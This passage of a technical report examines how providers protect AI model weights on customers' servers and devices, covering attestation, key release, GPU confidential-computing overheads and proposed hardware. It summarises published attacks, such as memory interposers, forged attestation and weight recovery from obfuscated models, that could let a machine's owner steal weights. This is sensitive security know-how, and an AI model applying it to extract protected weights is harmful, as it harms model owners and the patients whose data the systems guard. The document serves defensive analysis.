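The design protects the provider from the hospital better than it protects the hospital from the provider. The provider supplies the guest image that handles the decrypted scans, and NVIDIA states that the design does not protect against a malicious guest image. It also does not protect against bugs in the inference software or an application that logs the scans. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that infrastructure operators have to worry about workloads that contain malicious code or try to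 break out into the host.

The hospital's best defence is probably its control over the network. It can let results reach the radiology system and block all other outbound connections from the guest image. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually reach agreement without unrestricted access to each other's source code. For "high-assurance" deployments, especially where code handles customers' data, it suggests they may still want a source review, an outside audit or evidence that others can reproduce the software build. A hospital should probably ask for at least one of these routinely.

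Both sides also depend on the administrators of the key-release authority, since NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator among the threats the design does not stop. An audit record at least makes misuse easier to find. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the key broker to report a release, a denial or a dependency error for each request, along with the policy version it applied. The record must not contain prompts, responses or keys.

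A dependency error means that a service the broker needs was unavailable. If a hospital's scan reader will not start, staff can use the recorded error to see whether their own server failed the check or something else broke. The verifier must also give a reason for each failure. The reason will often be harmless, because routine firmware updates also change the measurements.

### An MRI scanner with five interested parties

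*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 conference talk by Trzupek, applies the same approach to an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. Trzupek is an executive at DigiCert, which sells a verification service for this purpose. Besides the AI vendor and the hospital, the talk considers three other parties. The device maker wants evidence that nobody has tampered with the scanner's firmware, the regulator wants evidence that the scanner runs the approved model version, and the patient wants limits on how others use the scan.

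Attestation suits the regulator's demand best, because the evidence can include a hash of the model, which the regulator can compare with the hash of the version it approved. The patient's demand is harder to meet, because somebody still has to examine what the approved software does with the scans.

Trzupek assigns the RFC 9334 role of attester to the scanner and the role of verifier to DigiCert. The device maker and AI vendor vouch for the equipment and supply approved values, while the regulator and the key broker are the relying parties. The hospital and the patient get no role, which is surprising because the talk lists patient data among the things that need protection. Under the health-data case in RFC 9334, the hospital would also be a relying party, and its systems would withhold scans until the evidence passed verification.

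Trzupek is more careful about old equipment. Hospitals use scanners that regulators approved years ago in a fixed configuration and that staff cannot easily take offline. Only some have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements of the software loaded at startup. A TPM does not encrypt memory, so a local administrator might still be able to read the weights there. For devices without a TPM, Trzupek proposes a fallback based on the device's original certificate, but this fallback proves only the state of the files.

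The talk includes the log of a real deployment, in which the system issued a certificate and released a model key about a second later. That deployment ran on a newly created confidential virtual machine, which Trzupek describes as the easy case, so the log is not evidence that the method works on an old scanner.

A refusal can also come at a dangerous moment. A company may want its model to stop as soon as a check fails, but a scanner should not shut down with a patient inside. Trzupek recommends enforcing the check at startup and at key release, repeating it between procedures, and defining a safe fallback in advance.

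### Who runs the verifier

Whoever controls the list of approved measurements can decide which software gets the key. If the hospital runs the verifier, a dishonest administrator could add a modified program to the list and use it to copy the weights. So could an outsider who stole the administrator's password. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the model owner loses its assurance whenever another party controls a key service protected only by software policies. RFC 9334 offers a partial remedy, which is to require the verifier to supply evidence about itself first, so that the provider can check that the hospital's verifier is running approved software with approved rules.

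The hospital has good reason to run the verifier for its own data. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, so an organisation may trust machines on its own premises but not identical ones elsewhere. The hospital's verifier could accept only servers in the hospital's own building.

The weights are safer if the provider runs the verifier. Corvex (2026), which rents out AI infrastructure, sells an arrangement in which the model builder checks the host's hardware and software before releasing any key. At a hospital, the provider could then stop the scan reader from starting, and so could a fault in the provider's service. The provider would also learn from the evidence which firmware the hospital runs, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that such details help attackers choose their targets. The hospital would also have no independent check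 on the provider's own program.

The remaining option is a third party. In an example from NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the security company Fortanix supplies the attestation workflow. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), a press release, describes SecretVM, a platform on which Intel checks the evidence. The foundation argues that a company that hosts a workload should not also certify it.

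That separation is sensible, but Intel is not entirely neutral. It may have no stake in the customer's workload, as the foundation points out, but it makes the chips it is checking. By default, it also applies a policy written by SCRT Labs, the company that ships SecretVM. Customers can add their own policies, but those who do not are relying on the platform vendor's rules, applied by Intel.

SecretVM can return results under several policies at once, so an operator, an auditor and a customer can each make their own check. A similar arrangement would probably suit the hospital best. The provider's verifier would protect the weights and the hospital's would protect the scans, both using evidence from the same server. A third-party verifier would be most useful to a regulator, who needs a result that neither the provider nor the hospital could influence.

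### Why both the runtime and the components need checking

A machine can pass attestation and still load the wrong model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, a program that can run different models without changes to its code. The loader's measurement is the same whether it loads the genuine model or a poisoned one, so the model needs a separate check.

Microsoft therefore has the verifier make two checks before any release. The verifier uses attestation to determine whether the runtime, meaning the software environment and the platform beneath it, can be trusted. It uses provenance to do the same for the components, which include the weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and indexes of searchable documents. The table applies both checks to the hospital.

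| Runtime trusted? | Components trusted? | What could happen after release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The approved model runs on an approved server, though a harmful input can still mislead it | Release |
| Yes | No | A sound server runs a poisoned model that misreads scans | Refuse |
| No | Yes | The genuine model runs on a compromised server, where an attacker copies the weights and scans from memory | Refuse |
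| No | No | An attacker can steal the scans and also falsify the results | Refuse |

A provider protecting only its own interests may need only to trust the runtime, since it already knows where its weights came from. The hospital needs to know both whether the runtime can be trusted and where the weights came from, and it should not treat the provider's release of the key as proof that everything on the server is fit for patients.

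A valid signature on a model may not show whether the machine that built the model was secure. Microsoft addresses this by treating the build system as another runtime and demanding evidence about it too, continuing back along the chain until the verifier reaches hardware it accepts. The industry is not fully ready for this because, according to Trzupek, weights and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) still lack the standard formats that firmware has for publishing approved values.

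The result of a check must also control what the machine can use. A verifier that only logs a failed check does not stop the machine from using a key it already has. Microsoft wants the evidence to determine whether a machine receives work, storage, an identity and credentials. It also wants each credential to be valid only for the approved runtime and a limited set of actions.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

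In September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a specification for deciding when and where a customer's machine may decrypt a provider's model weights. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer". A provider can write conditions for decryption into a contract, but the contract gives it no technical way to enforce them once the weights leave its servers. Under the manifest, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder, and the builder can withdraw access later.

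OPAQUE calls it an open standard, though so far it is a developer preview from one company. It consists of the specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite with 91 checks. The key exchange follows the steps described above, with single-use challenges and a key sealed to one running workload.

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential-computing servers in the Azure and Google clouds. These runs are evidence that the protocol works with real chips, but they do not cover the small boards and old scanners that many customers own. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds make it easier for outsiders to confirm that the software they receive matches the published source code.

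The public demonstration does much less. It runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. No chip measures or signs anything, and nothing isolates the code that holds the key from the code that requests it.

The 91 checks fall into four levels, with 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPUs, so someone could presumably pass all 91 on a laptop without a TEE.

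Such tests are still useful because a broker that accepts an expired challenge or a wrong measurement would be dangerous on any hardware. But a provider cannot use a perfect score to judge a particular hospital's server, so it needs to test the machine it plans to use separately. Even that test would not show whether someone had already extracted the chip's signing key, which would let an attacker forge valid evidence.

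### How a cloud design divides the same decisions

In the cloud version of the hospital example, the hospital sends its scans to a data centre instead of running the model itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for this arrangement, though they note that providers can also use confidential computing to deploy models on customers' premises. A cloud company owns the machines and starts the TEE. The model owner encrypts the weights, sets the conditions for releasing the key and may also run the key service. The hospital controls only which data it sends and who may decrypt that data.

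Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, in the model owner's account. An attacker who takes over that account's administrator login can give themselves access by editing the service's policy, then decrypt the weights. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, because it controls the machines that run the key service.

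The model owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, which keeps the key from the cloud company. The owner then has to build a secure key service, connect it over an outside network and check the attestation evidence correctly, all of which are difficult. Finally, the key service can run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. This arrangement is the safest for the key but is hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

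When a hospital owns the server, little changes except the location. If the key service ran on the hospital's own machines, protected only by a software policy, the hospital would have the same control over the keys as the cloud company has in the most convenient design. The hospital also has a stronger motive to look at the weights, since it is the provider's customer and might prefer not to pay. The provider will therefore usually want to run the key service itself or put it inside the TEE. Putting it inside the TEE could also help where the connection is unreliable.

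In the cloud, the model owner has more ways to supervise releases, such as logging every use of the key and investigating any it does not recognise. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when the system needs to decrypt the weights. A provider could do the same for a hospital, but the hospital might have to wait for the provider each time it restarted the server.

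When the model runs in the cloud, the hospital also has to decide whether to release its scans. In the simpler design, the hospital sends encrypted scans to the cloud company, which decrypts them and passes them to the TEE, so the hospital must trust the company. In the end-to-end design, the hospital's software first checks the attestation evidence, then encrypts each scan so that only the program inside the TEE can read it. A hospital with its own server keeps its scans in the building, but it still needs to know what the provider's program does with them.

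The cloud paper offers the hospital more on that point than NVIDIA's design for customers' premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code of the program inside the TEE. They also want each party to be able to build the program and compare the result with the published copy, because a party that built it alone could add a function that leaks data. A generic loader contains none of the model owner's secrets, so the owner loses little by publishing it.

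Some providers will resist, because the software around a model can be valuable too. Microsoft notes that a provider's intellectual property may include the components that handle the weights, and suggests that they may deserve the same protection. The provider would then be asking the hospital to send patients' scans into a program it cannot read. To address this, an independent organisation could own and build the program and publish evidence that it matches the audited source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as an option, but warn that somebody still has to check that the assurances are genuine.

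## Protecting a model while it runs

After a machine has passed its checks and received the key, it still has to decrypt the weights, because ordinary chips cannot compute with encrypted numbers. Current hardware can prevent the administrator of a server with separate GPUs from accessing the decrypted copy, though this slows the server modestly, but it mostly cannot provide the same protection on a small device whose processor and AI accelerator share one memory.

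### From disk to GPU on a server

The hospital server in the earlier examples would run the provider's program in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software. The host, meaning the physical machine's operating system and management software, can normally read everything in it. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents this by encrypting the machine's memory with a key that the host cannot obtain. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with such a machine. It requires an Intel processor with a feature called TDX or an AMD processor with one called SEV, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

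The weights travel from the disk to the GPU in four steps:

1. The confidential virtual machine reads the encrypted file from disk, and the provider's program decrypts it there. Anyone who copies the server's main memory at this point gets only encrypted data.
2. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA's driver therefore encrypts the weights again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the host can also see.
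3. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered them, decrypts them and stores them in a protected region of its own memory.
4. The GPU's computing cores read the weights from that region in plain form. The hardware stops the cores from writing anywhere outside the region, and a separate copying engine encrypts whatever leaves it.

NVIDIA adapted the sealed region from an older feature that stopped decoded films from leaking out of a graphics card.

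NVIDIA publishes few details of the system, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out its design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100, a Hopper GPU, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. At startup, the driver and the GPU agree on one secret and derive 44 keys from it for different channels and directions. A counter also advances with each message, so an attacker who resends a recorded encrypted message only causes an error.

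The GPU also blocks the host from reading most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million control-register positions that the host can address. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions still gave real values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do. The bounce buffers also leak a little information, because the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying labels readable. A hostile host can therefore follow the commands and might repeat or drop some. None of the leaks that Gu and colleagues confirmed exposes weights, but they could not assess the route that AI programs normally use to copy their own data, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed.

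Access rules protect the weights in the GPU's memory, but the weights are not encrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the GPU rereads the weights every time it runs the model, and that encrypting the memory would slow every read. Anyone who got around the access rules or read the memory chips directly would get the weights unencrypted. Reading the chips is hard because they are sealed in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues expect that an attempt would probably ruin the GPU. NVIDIA does not promise protection against such sophisticated physical attacks.

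NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition does encrypt traffic to and from its memory chips, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). These chips are outside the GPU's package, where a probe could reach them more easily. The notes do not include a figure for how much the encryption slows the card.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. A confidential virtual machine can use eight Hopper GPUs, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, also in groups of up to eight. NVIDIA advertises protection for a rack of 72 GPUs in its newer Rubin generation.

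### What the protection costs

The most detailed public measurements on Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably has an interest in showing a low performance loss, but their method is careful. They ran each test twice on the same server, disks and B200 GPUs, changing only whether the protection was on. They also restarted the machine between runs, after an early test without these precautions had shown a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%.

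Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, the amount of text the server produces per second, while poorly configured software lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. The table gives the main results behind these ranges and two worse results that the ranges don't include. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
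| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

Almost all of the slowdown comes from communication. The GPU computes at its usual speed because the data in its own memory is unencrypted, but data that crosses an encrypted boundary takes longer to transfer.

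The slowdown from protection is clearest in the commands that the main processor sends to start each small piece of work on the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds with protection off and 15.7 with it on. This delay adds up because a language model can need nearly 200 commands for every token. Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, running in vLLM and answering eight requests at once. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds with protection off and 6.79 with it on. vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, and an extra 12.25 microseconds for each adds about 2.27 milliseconds, which is nearly the whole difference. The encryption itself used only 0.5% of the processor's time.

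Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In an artificial test that recorded the whole step, protection made each step 1.04 times as long, compared with 2.41 times without recording. Real programs such as vLLM record the sequence in pieces, so they still send many commands.

The 34 to 39% loss has another cause: the GPU has to wait while each finished token is copied back to the main processor. Serving software normally makes this copy while the GPU starts on the next token, but with protection on, the copy has to finish first. In one test, output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a background task, which together with other patches brought the loss on a single GPU below 1%. In June 2026 this fix was not yet standard in the common serving programs, so a customer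 that installed one unmodified could well have seen the larger loss.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that patches cannot remove. It reduced the bandwidth between them by roughly 10 to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long. GPUs that share the work of each layer exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so the delay per output token is greater when the answer is short. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed. A hospital model that processes a long patient record and returns two lines would probably have one of the larger slowdowns, unless it fits on one GPU.

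Protection also slows model loading. Copies from main memory to the GPU ran at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without protection. A 40-gigabyte model would take roughly 4 to 11 seconds to load instead of less than one. This delay hardly matters on a server that runs for weeks.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on the related B300 GPU shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, with an average just under 4%. Only two of the 14 results reach 98%. Jain and colleagues, who propose their own software defence, cite response times about 10 to 20% longer. A customer with patched software, whose model gives long answers, can probably expect a loss of a few percent.

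Asad and Grunseid did not measure the startup checks or models spread across several servers. Such models would probably slow down more, because the protection blocks the direct path between a network card and the GPU's memory. They also assumed the protection was secure, and their description of weights in GPU memory as encrypted seems to be a mistake. A newer standard called TDISP could reduce the slowdown by letting the GPU reach the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, without bounce buffers. The processor, the GPU and their software must all support TDISP, and the server they tested did not yet have that support.

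### Why the server design does not suit small devices

The server design depends on a GPU with its own memory. Phones, cameras and vehicle computers usually combine the processor, the AI accelerator and the camera hardware on one chip with one shared memory, so there is no separate GPU memory to isolate. This is why an administrator could copy whole models from a Jetson board. Most small devices also use Arm processors, which lack Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV.

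One remedy is to reserve part of the shared memory for protected work. Naskar points out that reserving 2 of a phone's 8 gigabytes leaves only 6 for everything else. Much of the reserved memory would also sit idle, because the accelerator uses only a small block of weights, called a tile, at a time.

Another remedy is to encrypt the whole shared memory. Naskar argues that existing products do this in pages of 4,096 bytes, so the device has to fetch a full page even when the accelerator needs much less. For a tile of t bytes, memory traffic then grows by this factor:

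⌈4096 / t⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Some steps in an image recogniser read only 128 bytes at a time, and 4096 / 128 = 32, so the device would move 32 times as much data as it uses. The small filters in some phone vision models take 288 bytes, and 4096 / 288 is about 14.2, which rounds up to 15.

The arithmetic is right, but the premise is doubtful. In the Intel and AMD systems Naskar names, software can choose which pages to encrypt, but an engine in the memory controller encrypts and decrypts much smaller blocks as they pass through it. The factor also falls to 1 for tiles of 4,096 bytes or more, and by Naskar's own figures, the layers that make up most of a language model have tiles that large. Naskar's stronger objection is that ordinary memory encryption also decrypts data for the main processor, so an administrator can still read the weights.

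### Tessera's decryption engine

Naskar's alternative is Tessera, a small decryption engine on the path between the shared memory and the accelerator. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory, and only the accelerator's private on-chip memory holds them in readable form. Three levels of keys make this possible:

1. The device maker gives each chip a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt the result. The maker burns the private key into the chip, where only a secure enclave, a small isolated processor, can use it.
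2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit model key. The developer then uses the chip's public key to encrypt the model key together with a hash that identifies the approved app. No other chip can open this package.
3. When the app starts, the enclave opens the package, checks the app against the hash and passes the model key to the decryption engine over a connection that the main processor cannot reach.

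The engine uses a common method called counter mode. It encrypts a counter with the model key to get a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, and combines the keystream with the data by an operation called XOR, which flips a data bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Applying the same keystream again restores the data. Tessera derives the counter from the place where the data are stored. For a 64-byte line of memory at address P, it is:

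counter = N ‖ ⌊P / 64⌋

N is a 96-bit number fixed for each model, ‖ means writing two numbers one after the other, and the brackets here mean rounding down. The second part has 32 bits, enough for 256 gibibytes of weights.

Each line needs its own counter because a repeated keystream would expose the weights. If two lines, A and B, share the keystream K, an attacker who XORs their encrypted versions gets (A ⊕ K) ⊕ (B ⊕ K) = A ⊕ B, because K cancels out. Some models contain many zeros, and if B is all zeros, the result is A. Deriving the counter from the address also lets the engine handle requests in any order and start generating the keystream before the data arrive.

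The formula is incomplete as Naskar writes it. The cipher, AES, produces only 16 bytes from each counter value, so a 64-byte line needs four values, but the formula supplies only one. Counting in 16-byte steps would fix that. Naskar also does not explain how a developer who encrypts the weights in advance could know the physical address where each device will load them.

When the accelerator requests a line of encrypted weights, the engine computes the keystream while the memory fetches the data. On a Jetson AGX Orin, Naskar measured 12.1 nanoseconds for a software version of this computation and 38.7 nanoseconds for the fetch, so the keystream should be ready before the data arrives. XORing the two to decrypt the weights adds one or two clock cycles. The engine then writes the decrypted weights into on-chip memory, where a hardware access rule blocks the main processor from reading them.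 The hardware wipes the weights and the key before another program can use the accelerator.

Naskar projects that Tessera would reach 98.4% of the memory's full bandwidth. This figure comes from a model, because nobody has built the chip. It depends largely on the assumption that decryption adds two cycles to every burst of 128, and it does not account for competition between programs for the memory.

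Tessera also does not detect tampering. If an attacker with physical access flips a bit of the encrypted weights in memory, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights. Naskar considers this the most urgent gap to close before production. Tampering may matter more than theft to a carmaker, since altered weights can change what the car recognises.

### Keeping only part of a model in a TEE

Many devices already have a trusted execution environment (TEE) in their main processor, but it has little memory and computes slowly, so running a whole language model there is rarely practical. Most of the model's computation is multiplication by large weight matrices, so some designs keep the lighter steps in the TEE and run the multiplications on a fast, untrusted GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how the TEE first disguises the weights so that a device owner who watches the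 GPU does not see the real ones.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case to show why it is difficult to hide a model's weights from the GPU that runs it. Let X be the input and W the weights. The trusted execution environment (TEE) adds a random mask R to the weights and gives the GPU W + R. The GPU returns X(W + R), which equals XW + XR, and the TEE subtracts XR to get the correct answer, XW. A fully random mask hides the weights well, but computing XR takes the TEE as long as computing XW would have, so using the GPU saves no time.

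Practical schemes therefore disguise the matrix in ways that the TEE can undo with little computation. They shuffle or rescale its columns, change a small share of its entries, or add a mask with a simple structure. Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes use one or more of these four methods, and that even all four together leave too much of the original matrix recognisable. Their attack produced close substitutes for models protected by earlier schemes. They report the same weakness in ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published at leading conferences in 2025.

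The attacker in this work is the device's owner, who records what the TEE sends to the GPU, knows which public model the provider started from, and has labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The attack succeeds if the substitute's accuracy comes within five percentage points of the original's, even if the exact weights are not recovered. The four test models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. If a provider had trained its model from scratch, the attacker would have no public model to start from.

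Two other results from 2026 also weaken the case for this approach. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks ArrowCloak with a different attack. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) attacks schemes that prepare their random masks in advance to save time, and shows that someone can exploit this by comparing several queries. *Amulet* (2025), which proposes a faster form of shielding, warns that leaving some layers undisguised also exposes some of what the model has learned.

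The best recent result in favour of partial shielding probably comes from Zhou and colleagues themselves. They added two disguises that mix the matrix more thoroughly, after which their attack did no better on average than one that could only send the model questions and read the answers. However, they tested the new version only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack, and they do not claim that the new version is secure in general. Researchers had broken ArrowCloak within about a year of its publication. Partial shielding will probably do little more than delay a determined owner.

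Software-only protection is even weaker against the machine's owner. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues propose, scatters a model's weights across GPU memory so that a raw copy of the memory is hard to interpret. They designed it for providers that rent GPUs but control their own operating system. They acknowledge that anyone who takes over the operating system can defeat CloakLM, and a customer that runs its own machine already has that control.

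### What edge devices offer today

Phones commonly have Arm's TrustZone, a TEE that is better suited to cryptographic keys than to large models. Naskar cites a design that keeps weights in TrustZone's on-chip memory and can hold at most 4 megabytes. Apple's 3-billion-parameter phone model would need about 1.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. The main protection for a phone's model is therefore probably the maker's control of the operating system, which keeps most owners from getting root privileges. Some makers do not encrypt the stored model file, as the SafetyCore case showed.

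Carmakers publish little about how their cars' computers protect weights in memory. The Berlin researchers' attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer shows that a carmaker's protections can fail. Some vehicles and robots use Jetson boards, which have the shared memory that Naskar exploited. A manufacturer can make that attack harder by locking owners out of administrator accounts.

Not every recent GPU supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer whose GB10 chip combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the GB10 does not support confidential computing, but the larger chips that pair an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU do not have this limit.

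SecurityInfoWatch reports that ZEDEDA, which makes software for managing edge devices, has partnered with the security company SecEdge on security for industrial equipment. The companies say many Arm devices have no TPM, the chip that stores startup measurements, and they offer a firmware version that works on existing hardware. It provides attestation, encrypted storage and a startup process that accepts only approved software. These features help against a stolen disk or replaced firmware but, like the TPM chip, do not protect weights in memory. The companies plan to protect the models themselves against copying and alteration but do not do so yet.

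A provider that wants hardware to keep the model's weights from the customer must require a server with a supported processor and GPU. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition may suit a hospital or factory whose model fits on one card, particularly because it also encrypts its memory. A factory that already has hundreds of small modules would have to replace them, move the model to a nearby server, or use a model whose copying would do the provider little harm.

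## Attacks by someone who controls the machine

Protection for models on a customer's server depends on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor features behind confidential virtual machines. Since autumn 2025, researchers have defeated both, some by adding a small circuit board to the server and others with software alone. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for several of the software attacks, but neither company plans to fix the hardware attacks. A customer that is willing to open its own server and has someone with the skill can therefore probably defeat the attestation that protects the key to the weights.

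### Attacks on the memory connection

A server processor with these features encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, the removable boards that hold the machine's working memory. An interposer is a small board that sits between a module and its socket, where it can watch or disturb the traffic. It can still help an attacker despite the encryption, because Intel and AMD left out two protections. Their encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and an observer can recognise repeats. The processor also cannot check freshness, meaning whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version or an old copy.

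Intel gave up stronger protection in its server design so that it could cover more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster: TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided deterministic encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes, while the server design covers up to a terabyte. A large language model would not fit in the memory covered by the earlier design.

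Two teams exploited these gaps in autumn 2025 on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory standards now in use. Battering RAM corrupts encrypted memory or replays old contents. It works against AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the board used in the attack costs under 50 euros. The attacker needs limited access to the motherboard to install it, and SecurityWeek reports that it can then stay there unnoticed. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without changing it. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the attack yielded an SGX machine's attestation key, the secret that the hardware uses to sign its evidence. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened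 by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack obtained the key within 45 minutes.

A few weeks later, in October 2025, Chuang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on WireTap, published TEE.fail, which does the same for under $1,000 on newer servers with DDR5 memory, which neither earlier result covered. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers took an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, the researchers recovered only a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which is bad for that program's owner but does not let anyone impersonate the chip.

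TEE.fail requires bulky equipment and has to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September, describes an attack using a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board makes the processor accept stale data as current. On Intel TDX, this was enough to forge attestation reports and open a protected virtual machine to inspection. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

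All of these attackers also need control of the server's software. This is hard for a burglar to get but easy for the customer, who has the administrator's password and can open the machine.

### Why a stolen attestation key matters so much

An attacker who extracts a server's attestation key can pretend to be a trustworthy server anywhere, so the harm is not limited to what is on that server.

A key broker checks a signature to confirm that a report comes from genuine hardware. Anyone who steals the chip's secret signing key can produce signatures that are indistinguishable from the chip's. The thief can then sign a false report that contains the measurement of the provider's approved program and the thief's own transport key. The broker then sends the decryption key to an ordinary computer with no protection.

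That computer doesn't have to belong to a customer. A broker that accepts evidence from any genuine, fully patched Intel server could do the provider more harm than one dishonest hospital, because a thief could buy such a server, extract its key at home and use the key to request the weights.

Chuang and colleagues attacked applications that run inside Intel TDX and rely on NVIDIA's GPU protection, including a chat program for language models. With forged Intel evidence, they passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer, while the work ran without any protection. They did this without breaking NVIDIA's chip. The provider normally relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm which GPU it is using, and the researchers had replaced that virtual machine with a forgery.

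AMD tries to limit the harm from a leaked key by giving each firmware version its own. The method uses a hash function H, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Every chip contains a secret root seed R, and firmware has a security version v from 0 to 255. Leaving out some details, the seed for version v is:

s(v) = R after 255 − v rounds of H

The secret for version 10, s(10), is R hashed 245 times, and s(11) is R hashed 244 times. A thief who steals s(10) can hash it once to get s(9), but cannot reverse the hash to get s(11). Installing version 11 therefore gives the machine a key the thief cannot compute, and a broker can require version 11 from then on.

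This works only while the seed R stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it using only software from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker who has R can compute the key for every firmware version, so demanding newer firmware no longer protects a broker against a chip whose seed has leaked. The attack needs full control of the host, including the ability to install outdated firmware. Milan servers are several years old, so a hospital might well buy one second-hand or keep an ageing one in use.

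### Attacks that need only software

Fabricked breaks AMD's promise more directly than any interposer does, because it stays within the threats that SEV-SNP is supposed to stop. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and the motherboard's startup firmware. AMD explicitly tells customers that they need not trust either. The researchers misdirected traffic inside the processor so that SEV-SNP appeared to start correctly while the attacker kept control of a crucial table of memory permissions.

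The attackers could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and their forged attestation succeeded every time. They made the chip sign a false measurement rather than extracting a key, so the attack works only on a server the attacker controls. A hospital could still use it to copy the model weights stored on its own server.

The researchers tested only one Zen 5 server because they had no suitable motherboard for older chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for three older series. AMD released the server fixes in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in April 2026. Most fixes for embedded versions, which are more likely to be used in factory equipment, followed in January and February, but one still had only a target date when the bulletin appeared. The bulletin also gives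 the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require, so a provider can refuse to send keys to unpatched servers.

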